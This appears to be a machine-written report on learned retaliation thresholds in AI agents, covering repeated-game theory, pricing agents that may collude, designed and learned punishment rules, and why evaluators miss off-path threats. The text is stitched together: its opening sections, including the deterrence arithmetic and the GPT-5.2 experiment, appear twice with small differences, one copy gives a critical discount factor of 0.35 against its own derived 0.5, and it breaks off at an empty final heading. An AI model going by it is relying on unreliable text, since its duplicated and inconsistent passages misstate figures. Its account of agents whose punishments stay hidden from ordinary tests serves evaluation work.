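# Learned retaliation thresholds in AI agents and how evaluators can find them

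## What a retaliation threshold is and why ordinary tests miss it

A retaliation threshold is the size, number or kind of deviations at which an agent stops tolerating a partner's behaviour and retaliates. The concept belongs to the theory of repeated games, in which the same parties interact many times and can respond to each other's earlier actions. Economists use the theory to explain how rival firms keep prices high, or how traders keep their bargains, without a court to enforce their agreements. Software agents now play repeated games too, when they set prices against the same competitors or negotiate repeatedly with the same counterpart.

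In this report, a deviation is a partner's action that departs from the pattern of play the agent has come to expect. Retaliation is a response that leaves the deviator worse off than if the agent had not responded. Retaliation counts as punishment only when it is part of a strategy for making deviation unprofitable, so punishment takes more evidence to establish.

Suppose a pricing agent sells against one rival and normally quotes 100. If the rival undercuts it but stays at 85 or above, the agent keeps quoting 100. If the rival quotes 84 or less, the agent drops to 60 for ten rounds, then returns to 100. An evaluator who doesn't know this rule tests whether the agent is aggressive by having the rival undercut it by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The agent quotes 100 every time, just as an agent that never retaliates would, so the evaluator reasonably reports that it is tolerant.

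### When a threat deters

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, at the same moment, and the payoffs in the version that most of the literature uses are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, so in a single meeting both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. Repetition changes this because a player can base its next move on the history, which is the sequence of both sides' moves so far. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history, including histories that never occur. The pricing agent's policy, for example, covers a cut of 40 even if no rival ever tries it. Situations that arise when everyone plays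 as usual are on-path, and those that arise only after a deviation are off-path.

Two common policies are tit-for-tat and the grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving, and clear enough for others to predict. The grim trigger is also nice and retaliatory, but it is unforgiving, because it cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. It is the simplest of the trigger strategies, which cooperate until a stated condition holds and then punish, either temporarily or permanently.

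Whether the threat in such a rule is enough to keep a partner in line depends on how much the partner cares about later rounds. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one round later against the same payoff now. One can also read it as the probability that the game goes on for another round; the mathematics hardly changes. Against a grim trigger, a partner who always cooperates earns

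3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A partner who defects takes 5 at once and then 1 in every round after that, since both sides now defect for good:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the partner is indifferent. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, state the general condition as a strict inequality: δ must exceed the one-round gain from defecting (here 5 − 3) divided by the gap between the defector's payoff and the payoff under punishment (here 5 − 1).

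A punishment can deter without lasting forever. Suppose both sides defect for k rounds after a deviation and then go back to cooperating. The deviator gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the k rounds, so the threat deters when δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. One round of punishment is not enough for a player who discounts the future at all. Two rounds deter if δ is above about 0.62, and ten rounds deter if it is slightly above 0.5, which is close to the figure for grim trigger. Tit-for-tat needs a more patient partner, with a δ of at least two thirds, because the partner can defect once, get 0 for one round while cooperating again, and return to 3 in the next.

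By the same arithmetic, the pricing agent's ten rounds at 60 deter a large cut if the rival's one-round gain from the cut is no more than its loss per round of price war times (δ + … + δ¹⁰). With δ at 0.9, that sum is about 5.9, so a rival that would lose 10 a round in the price war should not make any cut that gains it less than about 59.

The inequality applies only to a partner who knows the rule and calculates the consequences, and only to deviations beyond the threshold. Cuts of 15 or less draw no retaliation, so a well-informed rival who profits from undercutting would price at 85. If every competitor in a market stopped at the same unusual price, that would be a clue worth investigating. An evaluator also can't use the inequality to infer how the agent will behave. A learned policy may punish far too weakly to deter anyone, or far more harshly than deterrence requires, and it will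 carry out whatever response it learned in training, whether or not that response is profitable.

### Why normal play cannot expose the threat

The table below shows how four policies respond to a partner who defects only in round 4. C stands for cooperate and D for defect. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner defects twice in a row.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
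| Partner | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

The four rows are identical through round 4, and they would have stayed identical throughout the game if the partner had never defected. The single defection separates grim trigger from tit-for-tat, but it doesn't distinguish tit-for-two-tats from an agent that never retaliates.

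More data of the same kind therefore does not help. Suppose an evaluator starts with odds of one to nine that the pricing agent has a threshold above 10. A log of a million rounds in which no rival cut by more than 10 is equally probable whether or not the agent has such a threshold, so the odds stay at one to nine. An accident could change them, such as a software fault that makes a rival quote 70. The evaluator would learn more about whether the threshold exists from that round and the ten after it than from the rest of the log.

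Only rounds after a defection give information about which conditional rule a player follows, so evaluators learn less about what sustains cooperation when players cooperate more. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against one another. Each match continued to another round with probability 0.8, well above grim trigger's critical discount factor of 0.35, so cooperation was easy to sustain in principle. When people played the model without chat, rounds after a defection made up 46.5 per cent of all rounds. With chat, cooperation rose sharply and the share fell to about 16 per cent. It was 13 per cent in the last three matches of the treatment that allowed one conversation at the start.

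The model's own results in that experiment are a reason for caution about inferring strategies from such records. Anwar and Georgalos fitted a mixture of six standard strategies to its play. Without chat, the fit was 90 per cent tit-for-tat. With one conversation beforehand, it was 47 per cent tit-for-tat and 43 per cent grim trigger, and with a conversation before every round, it was 64 per cent tit-for-tat and 23 per cent unconditional cooperation. The model was the same fixed version each time. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the variation to the different histories the model met, but that explanation seems to me too hasty to accept in full.

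## What a retaliation threshold is and why ordinary tests miss it

A retaliation threshold is the size, number or kind of deviations at which an agent stops tolerating a partner's behaviour and retaliates. The concept belongs to the theory of repeated games, which studies parties who interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier actions. Economists use the theory to explain how rival firms keep prices high, or how traders keep their bargains, without a court to enforce them. Software agents now play such games too, when they set prices against the same competitors or negotiate many times with the same counterpart.

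Here, a deviation is an action by a partner that departs from the pattern of play the agent has come to expect. Retaliation is a response that leaves the deviator worse off than if the agent had not responded. Retaliation counts as punishment only when it is part of a strategy for making deviation unprofitable, so showing punishment takes more evidence than showing retaliation.

Suppose a pricing agent competes with one rival and normally quotes 100. If the rival undercuts it by 15 or less, the agent keeps quoting 100. If the rival undercuts it by more than 15, the agent drops to 60 for ten rounds, then returns to 100. An evaluator who doesn't know this rule tests whether the agent is aggressive by trying every whole-number cut from 1 to 10. The agent quotes 100 in all ten trials, just as an agent that never retaliates would, so the evaluator reasonably classifies it as tolerant.

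### When a threat deters

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, at the same moment. In a common version the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Payoff to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, so in a single meeting both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by cooperating. Repetition changes this because a player can base its next move on the history, meaning the sequence of moves both sides have made so far. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history, including histories that never occur. The pricing agent's policy, for example, covers a cut of 40 even though rivals might never try one. Situations that arise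 when everyone plays as usual are on-path, and those that arise only after a deviation are off-path.

Two policies that come up often are tit-for-tat and the grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving, and clear enough for others to predict. The grim trigger is also nice and retaliatory, but it does not forgive. It cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects permanently. It is the simplest of the trigger strategies, which cooperate until some stated condition holds and then punish, either temporarily or permanently.

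Whether the threat in such a rule keeps a partner in line depends on how much the partner cares about later rounds. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one round later against the same payoff now. One can also read it as the probability that the game goes on for another round; the mathematics hardly changes. Against a grim trigger, a partner who always cooperates earns

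3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A partner who defects takes 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, since both sides now defect for good:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5, and the partner is indifferent at exactly 0.5. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) gives the general condition that δ must exceed the one-round gain from defecting (here 5 − 3) divided by the gap between the defector's payoff and the payoff under punishment (here 5 − 1).

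A temporary punishment can be enough to deter defection. Suppose both sides defect for k rounds and then go back to cooperating. The deviator gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the k rounds, so the threat deters when δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. One round is never enough for a player who discounts the future at all. Two rounds are enough if δ is above about 0.62, and ten are enough if it is just above 0.5, which is almost the same threshold as for the grim trigger. Tit-for-tat needs a more patient partner, with a δ of at least two thirds, because a partner can defect once, get 0 for a single round while returning to cooperation, and get 3 again in the next round.

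The same arithmetic applies to the pricing agent. Its ten rounds at 60 deter a large cut if the rival's one-round gain from the cut is no more than the rival's loss per round of price war times (δ + … + δ¹⁰). With δ at 0.9, that sum is about 5.9, so a rival that would lose 10 a round in the price war should avoid any large cut that gains it less than about 59.

The inequality describes a partner who knows the rule and calculates the payoffs, and it applies only to deviations beyond the threshold. Cuts of 15 or less draw no retaliation, so a well-informed rival who profits from undercutting would price at 85. If every competitor in a market stopped at the same unusual price, that would be a clue worth following up. An evaluator also cannot use the inequality to infer how the agent will behave, because a learned policy may punish too weakly to deter anyone or more harshly than deterrence requires.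 The agent will respond as training has shaped it to, whether or not the response is profitable.

### Why normal play cannot expose the threat

The table below shows four policies playing against a partner who defects in round 4 and cooperates in every other round. C stands for cooperate and D for defect. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner defects twice in a row.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
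|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

The four policies make identical moves through round 4, and they would have continued to do so if the partner had never defected. The partner's single defection is enough to distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, but tit-for-two-tats still looks like an agent that never retaliates.

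More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the odds at one to nine that the pricing agent has a threshold above 10. A log of a million rounds in which no rival cut by more than 10 is equally probable whether or not the agent has such a threshold, so the odds after reading it are still one to nine. An accident could change them, such as a software fault that makes a rival quote 70 one afternoon. The evaluator would learn more about whether such a threshold exists from that round and the ten after it than from the rest of the log.

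When players cooperate more, there is less data for working out which rules sustain the cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against one another. Each match continued to another round with probability 0.8, well above the grim trigger's critical discount factor of 0.35, so cooperation was easy to sustain in principle. Only rounds after a defection give information about which conditional rule a player follows. When people played the model without chat, such rounds made up 46.5 per cent of the total. With chat, cooperation rose sharply and the share fell to about 16 per cent.

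The model's own results show why it is risky to infer strategies from such records. Anwar and Georgalos fitted a mixture of six standard strategies to its play. Without chat, the fit was 90 per cent tit-for-tat. With one conversation beforehand, it was 47 per cent tit-for-tat and 43 per cent grim trigger, and with a conversation before every round, it was 64 per cent tit-for-tat and 23 per cent unconditional cooperation. The same fixed version of the model played each time. The paper attributes the variation to the different histories the model met. That is plausible, but what the two sides agreed in chat could also change how the model responds to a defection. Either way, the fitted labels are not a reliable guide to the model's off-path rule.

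In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked people directly for their strategies and found that statistical methods could identify the same strategies from round-by-round play fairly well, but only under certain conditions. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people built models to fit records of play. When several strategies fitted equally well, the subjects leaned towards punishment strategies. So when a log shows no retaliation, one evaluator may judge the agent harmless and another may judge it menacing, both without evidence.

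Researchers can get around this problem with human subjects by asking for the whole rule in advance. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had 394 students pick one of ten complete strategies before each game, which a computer then played out. A trained pricing agent has no such menu. A language model will answer if asked, but what players say they will do is a poor guide to what they do. In matches with chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos found that players who threatened to punish did so in only half of the 108 cases where their partner defected.

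A threat that works leaves even less evidence, because the agent never has to carry it out. The agent with the most effective threat therefore has the fewest retaliations in its log. Writers on nuclear strategy have argued over this problem for decades. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, deterrence is "usually proved by absence", but the absence of a nuclear war does not prove that threats prevented one.

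*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) makes this point formally for pricing software. It studies firms that set prices by Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and, once it stops experimenting, picks the action with the highest value. The paper describes three rules that such a table can hold. The first charges the high price whatever happened in the previous round. The second is a grim trigger, which drops to the competitive price permanently after any departure from the high price. The third also drops to the competitive price but then climbs back in steps. Under the paper's conditions, all three produce the same high price in every round after experimentation ends, so the price series alone can't show which rule a firm has learned. The punishments in the second and third rules stay in the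 table unused. The first rule contains no threat, so a rival would generally gain by undercutting but never tries.

The agent's partners are no better placed than the evaluator to know its threshold. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) used the term "self-confirming equilibrium" in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* for situations in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. These situations can repeat indefinitely because no player sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. A rival that has never cut its price by more than 5 may believe that a cut of 6 would start a price war, or that no cut would ever bring retaliation. Years of dealing with the pricing agent would correct neither mistake, so interviewing experienced partners is not a substitute for a test.

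The remaining option is to provoke the agent, but a player in the game can lose a lot by doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Li, who designed the winning entry in a later tournament modelled on Axelrod's, faced this problem. Three well-chosen moves, beginning with a defection, could have identified any opponent from a list of familiar strategies, but the opening defection would have ended all further cooperation with a grim trigger. Li settled for playing tit-for-tat over the first six rounds, which sacrifices less but cannot distinguish any two nice strategies. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test scenarios for groups of learning agents, includes one partner that turns on the player after a single defection and another that allows one before it turns. The player cannot know which it has met, so according to the suite's notes it is better simply to cooperate.

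That is sound advice for a player who wants points, but an evaluator wants to know which partner it is facing. Unlike the player, it can switch off the agent's learning, provoke a copy, discard it and start again from the same position. The forced-deviation test builds on this by comparing a run containing a deviation with an otherwise identical run without one.

### What an evaluator has to establish

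Whether an agent retaliates is too coarse a question, because two agents can both retaliate and have almost nothing else in common. Evaluators need to establish six things.

The first thing to establish is the size of deviation that triggers retaliation. The prisoner's dilemma is little help with this because a defection there has only one size, while prices, quantities and delays vary by degree. The pricing agent retaliates against any cut over 15, so a series of trials that stops at 10 can show only that single cuts of up to 10 drew no response.

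Deviations may also add up until they trigger retaliation. Gill and Rosokha sort strategies into provocable ones, which defect immediately after the partner's first defection, and lenient ones, which do not. Tit-for-two-tats and the *Melting Pot 2.0* partner that allows one strike are both lenient. The pricing agent, as described, judges each cut by itself. Another agent might keep a running total and start a price war when the total passed 40. It would not retaliate in any trial of a single small cut, but it would after five cuts of 10 in a row.

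Retaliation can also depend on who deviates. An agent with several competitors might retaliate against a large one and ignore a small one. The agent's own deviation can also trigger punishment. In the grim trigger strategy that Chica and colleagues analyse, every firm moves to the competitive price if any firm charged something other than the agreed price in the previous round, so firms that kept to the agreement are punished too. By contrast, one of the ten strategies in Gill and Rosokha's menu defects in the first round and then plays grim trigger while ignoring its own opening defection. An evaluator who makes only one rival deviate will not learn whether the agent responds differently to other rivals or to its own deviations.

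Severity is how much the response reduces the deviator's earnings in each round, compared with no response. The pricing agent's quote of 60 is visible, but the deterrence inequality uses the rival's lost profit, which depends on the market as well as the quote.

To see that the pricing agent's price war ends, an evaluator has to watch for eleven rounds after the cut. An evaluator who stops after five cannot distinguish ten rounds of retaliation from a grim trigger. The GPT-5.2 experiment had the same problem because its matches had an expected length of only five rounds. Without chat, the model punished for 2.4 rounds on average, and in roughly six cases out of ten it was still punishing when the match ended.

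Those figures also don't show whether the model forgives. Tit-for-tat and the grim trigger both answer a participant who keeps defecting with an unbroken run of defections, so an evaluator can tell them apart only if the deviator goes back to cooperating. The pricing agent follows a third rule, holding its price at 60 for ten rounds even if the rival returns to 100 in the first. An agent may also forgive only once. Parilina and colleagues study a strategy that punishes the first deviation for a limited time and then lets cooperation resume, but answers the second by defecting until the end of the game. An evaluator who sees the pricing agent return to 100 in the eleventh round should therefore have the rival cut by 20 again before recording that the agent forgives.

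## How an agent comes to have a threshold

An agent can have a retaliation threshold because a designer wrote one into its policy, or because training produced one that nobody intended. The rationale for using a threshold predates both kinds of agent and comes from the economics of cartels.

### Why a sensible punisher tolerates small deviations

A grim trigger suits players who see exactly what their partners did, but firms often can't see what their rivals did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel in which each firm chooses how much to produce and cannot see what the others produce. All of them see the market price, but it depends on random changes in demand as well as on total output, so a low price can mean either that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak.

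The cartel's rule therefore uses the price alone. Firms restrict their output as long as the price stays above a trigger price. When it falls below the trigger, they start a price war, in which they all produce as much as they would without a cartel for a fixed number of periods. Then they restrict output again. With a suitable trigger and a long enough price war, no firm gains by cheating. Price wars still happen, because demand sometimes slumps. The firms can work out that weak demand caused the low price, since they know that cheating is unprofitable. They still have to start the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

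The pricing agent faces the same problem if it has to estimate its rival's price. Suppose the error in its estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and the agent starts a ten-round price war whenever the estimated cut exceeds its threshold. As before, the rival loses 10 a round in a price war and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table compares three thresholds.

| Threshold | Rounds per false alarm against an honest rival | Share of rounds lost to needless price wars | Chance that a real cut of 10 starts a war | Largest gain from that cut that the threat can outweigh |
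|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 18.5% | 50% | about 25 |
| 15 | 741 | 1.3% | 16% | about 9 |
| 20 | 31,600 | 0.03% | 2.3% | about 1.3 |

The last column is the extra chance of a war that the cut brings, multiplied by the discounted cost of the war. With a threshold of 10, the agent spends almost a fifth of its time fighting a rival that has done nothing. A threshold of 15 removes most of that waste, but a rival that cuts by 10 for one round escapes retaliation about five times in six. Raising the threshold to 20 saves only another 1.3 per cent of rounds and loses most of the remaining deterrence, so it makes sense only against a rival with little to gain from a cut of 10.

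Noise also gives an evaluator evidence of a threshold in ordinary play, because an agent that misreads prices will sometimes retaliate against a deviation that never happened. In a log of 1,000 rounds with an honest rival, an agent with a threshold of 10 is almost certain to do so at least once. The chance is about 74 per cent for a threshold of 15 and 3 per cent for a threshold of 20. If the log records the rival's true prices, the evaluator will see the agent drop its price to 60 while the rival was quoting 100, and could easily dismiss this as a bug. Checking the agent's own estimate of the rival's price at that moment can help show whether it was retaliating.

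A punisher must also choose between frequent, mild punishment and rare, harsh punishment, and the theory favours the latter. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce as explaining that a wider set of triggering observations is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the pricing example, an estimated cut of 10 is about 7 times as likely if the rival really cut by 10 as if it didn't cut, and an estimated cut of 20 is about 400 times as likely. An agent that punishes only on the stronger evidence punishes innocent rivals less often, but it needs a harsher penalty to deter as much. This is a problem for evaluators because an efficient punisher rarely retaliates but does a lot of damage when it does.

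People may punish more harshly than the cartel in Green and Porter's model. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports experiments in which permanent price wars fit the data better than temporary ones.

### Thresholds that designers write in

One of the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma is defection, but in most other games a designer has to decide what counts as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, measured defection by what the partner gains. Their agent, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), plays games such as Coins, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

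The agent first learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. It learns a cooperative policy when the reward is the two players' combined score, and a selfish policy when each player's reward is its own score. In a real game it begins with the cooperative policy and computes a debit after each of the partner's moves:

debit = partner's expected score after the move it made − partner's expected score after the move the cooperative policy recommends.

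The agent estimates both terms by simulating how the game would continue. It adds up the debits, and when the total passes a threshold T, it plays the selfish policy for k turns, resets the total to zero and cooperates again. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained, by a safety factor α. A higher T makes the agent more robust to errors in its estimates but lets the partner gain more before it is punished. A higher α strengthens the deterrent but makes each false alarm more harmful. Debits do not decay over time, so small deviations add up even when they are far apart.

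Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent with no tolerance, which turns permanently selfish as soon as its partner makes a move that the agent's own cooperative policy would not have made. Two of these agents averaged 2 points each in Coins, the same as two selfish agents. Two amTFT agents averaged 63, and two unconditional cooperators averaged 68. Cooperative players can take different routes to the same coins, and the intolerant agent treats the difference as defection. So in a game of any complexity, cooperation needs some tolerance to survive.

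An amTFT agent has to see its partner's moves. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, removed that requirement by having the agent look only at its own rewards. In their game Fishery, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 and mature fish 3, and fish mature as they swim across, so a cooperative agent leaves the young ones for its partner. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above

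T = (1 − s) × (average reward if both cooperate) + s × (average reward if only the agent cooperates),

where the slack s, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is.

With this rule, the number of defections the agent tolerates depends on how long the relationship has lasted. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a slack of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, one defection brings the average down to 2.7 and the agent stops cooperating. After ninety such rounds, it takes ten defections. An evaluator who tests a fresh copy will therefore find that it tolerates far fewer defections than the same agent in a long-running deployment. The partner can also restore cooperation early by giving the agent extra reward, which the paper calls "giving flowers to apologize".

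Judging a partner by results is slow when the results are noisy. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this with a version of the video game Pong in which scoring a point earns 1 and costs the opponent 2. In a riskier variant, the opponent instead loses 20 points with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is the same. Against a selfish partner, their agent that judges by results scored 4.6 points less than a selfish agent would have in the ordinary game, and 12.2 points less in the risky one. The amTFT agent, which responds to expected harm before it occurs, scored only 3.1 points less in the risky game.

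*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) describes an agent that also considers its own payoff but has stricter conditions for punishment. Each round of these games consists of many moves, and the agent has a target way of playing them. It punishes a departure from the target only if the departure lowered its expected payoff and its expected total for the round is now below a running average of its recent rounds. It keeps punishing until the partner is worse off by a set margin than if the partner had complied. Because the running average falls when the agent's income falls, a partner could in principle worsen the terms gradually without provoking punishment.

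A designer can also make the severity depend on the offence. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent trains a network that divides a total probability of 1 among the partner's actions, giving more to those that would hurt the agent more. An action counts as defection if it gets more than an equal share, and the fine is proportional to that share, so severity jumps at the cut-off and rises from there. In a game where players pay into a common pool, the fine was zero for a full contribution, 0.70 and 0.79 of full strength for two partial contributions, and full strength for paying nothing.

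These agents also punish less often when punishment has failed to reduce the partner's defections. That saves them money, but it could mislead an evaluator. If the evaluator's scripted partner defects no matter how the agent responds, the agent will appear more tolerant the longer the test runs.

The threshold can also be a standard of proof. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché (2020) consider agents that are still learning while they play, so even an honest partner's behaviour keeps changing. Their agent runs a statistical test of the hypothesis that its partner is following a cooperative learning algorithm, and punishes when it rejects the hypothesis. The agent responds to accumulated evidence, so whether a given deviation triggers punishment depends on what came before it.

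### Whether to build retaliation in

The argument for retaliation is that partners can exploit an agent that never retaliates. In Coins, an unconditional cooperator facing a selfish player scored 58 points less than a selfish agent would have, while amTFT, which retaliates, scored 16 less. Lerer and Peysakhovich then let a new agent learn the game against a fixed opponent. It learned to take every coin when playing the unconditional cooperator. When playing amTFT, it learned to leave coins of the other player's colour alone, and both players scored more than two selfish agents did when playing each other. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because it shows retaliation changing what the partner learned to do, as well as limiting the damage.

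The first argument against retaliation is that it can misfire. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's ordinary Pong game, two unconditional cooperators scored 0 each, while two amTFT agents scored −1.6 each. In the risky version, the scores were −0.7 and −3.6. No selfish player took part in these matches, so the amTFT agents scored lower because they were ready to retaliate. Punishment can also hurt the punisher when it is deserved. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the punisher loses as much as the target.

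A partner may not understand the punishment either. Crandall points out that many learning algorithms have difficulty detecting it because their description of the current situation omits the history that would connect the penalty to the offence. One of Crandall's alternatives is an agent that anticipates profitable deviations and acts to make them unprofitable beforehand, so it doesn't need to punish them afterwards.

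A threat that keeps two pricing agents cooperating also keeps their customers paying more. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) observe in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that machine-learning researchers generally want agents to cooperate, while economists studying prices call the same behaviour collusion.

Clifton and Riché want punishment that is just severe enough to deter and that eventually ends. They avoid the grim trigger, even though it would also support an equilibrium. Their approach seems right for agents whose partners can adapt. If a partner can't learn or can't see the punishment, there is little reason to retaliate except to limit losses. A designer who builds in retaliation has good reason to publish the threshold, because partners can't take a threat into account if they don't know about it. Evaluators could also then check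 the agent against a stated rule.

### Thresholds that nobody wrote in

Training can produce retaliation without any instruction to retaliate. Bertrand and colleagues prove this for Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with agents that remember only the previous round. Four policies matter in the proof:

| Policy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one defected |
|---|---|---|---|
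| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, answers a single defection with one round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. Unlike tit-for-tat, Pavlov is stable in this setting when an agent learns against a copy of itself. The only other stable policies are always defect and grim trigger.

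The proof follows two agents that share one table of estimated values and begin by always defecting. The initial estimates are optimistic, so they overstate the value of some untried moves. As the agents keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls towards its true, low value. Once it drops below the untested estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, they try cooperating there. This change, called lose-shift, makes them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then falls in the same way, until cooperating has the higher estimate there too. The agents are now playing the Pavlov strategy, and they continue to play it.

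The agents reach this result only with suitable starting values, small learning steps and little random exploration. When they made a random move 20 per cent of the time, none of the runs ended in cooperation. The discount factor, which sets how much future payoffs count, must also exceed the gain from defecting divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed. Bertrand and colleagues use payoffs with a smaller temptation, for which a discount factor of 0.6 is enough. They also found that agents with neural networks instead of tables reached Pavlov after initial training against a random player.

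These agents retaliate because their starting policy did, not because they learned to punish. In the version of the proof without exploration, both agents always make the same move, so neither ever experiences a round in which only one defects, and the instruction to defect after such a round stays as it was. With exploration, such rounds do occur, but the proof relies on their being rare enough that the relevant estimates hardly move. The finished policy still retaliates, so a partner who defected would be worse off.

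The shared table is another limitation, since rival firms wouldn't normally have one. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables still cooperate most of the time, but drift among several strategies rather than settling permanently on Pavlov.

In *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024) cover a much wider range of games and a family of learning methods that includes gradient ascent, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its expected reward. They consider equilibria in which players remember a limited number of rounds and any player who changes its behaviour on-path does strictly worse. Learners that start close enough to such an equilibrium reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if their steps are small enough. Some of these equilibria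 rely on trigger strategies, including in cases where players see only a noisy public signal, as Green and Porter's firms do.

The theorem does not give the probability that training starts close enough. It also guarantees a match with the equilibrium only for on-path play, so the learners could learn the cooperative play that a trigger strategy supports but respond differently, or much more weakly, off-path.

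In the pricing model of Chica and colleagues, high prices can emerge without any threat of retaliation. The firms can start with a table that gives every price an estimated value of zero. If every firm happens to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase, only that price's estimated value rises. The firms then keep charging it because they never learned that undercutting is more profitable. Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, but with two firms and fifteen possible prices, their lower bound on that probability is at most about 1 in 50,000. Firms can get locked into the competitive price in the same way. For the grim trigger, they give conditions on the finished table but don't estimate how often training meets them.

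None of these proofs yields a graded threshold like the pricing agent's. The rules that designers wrote all allow small deviations, except for the intolerant agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built for comparison. The learned rules in the proofs don't allow even small deviations, including in the model of Chica and colleagues, where firms can choose among many prices. A table has a separate entry for each combination of prices, so the entries for prices of 99 and 100 need not agree.

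Learning could still produce a graded threshold in at least two ways. If partners in training often made small accidental cuts and seldom made large ones, an agent that punished every cut would spend much of its time in price wars. Its rewards would then favour tolerance, for the same reason that Green and Porter's cartel needs a low trigger price. A neural network also tends to give similar responses to similar inputs, so an agent that had learned to answer 100 with 100 might also answer 95 with 100, even if it had never encountered 95. Both are conjectures, and a better guide to what learned agents do is experiments such as those of Calvano and colleagues, who forced trained pricing agents to deviate and watched their rivals respond.

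## Forcing a deviation and measuring the response

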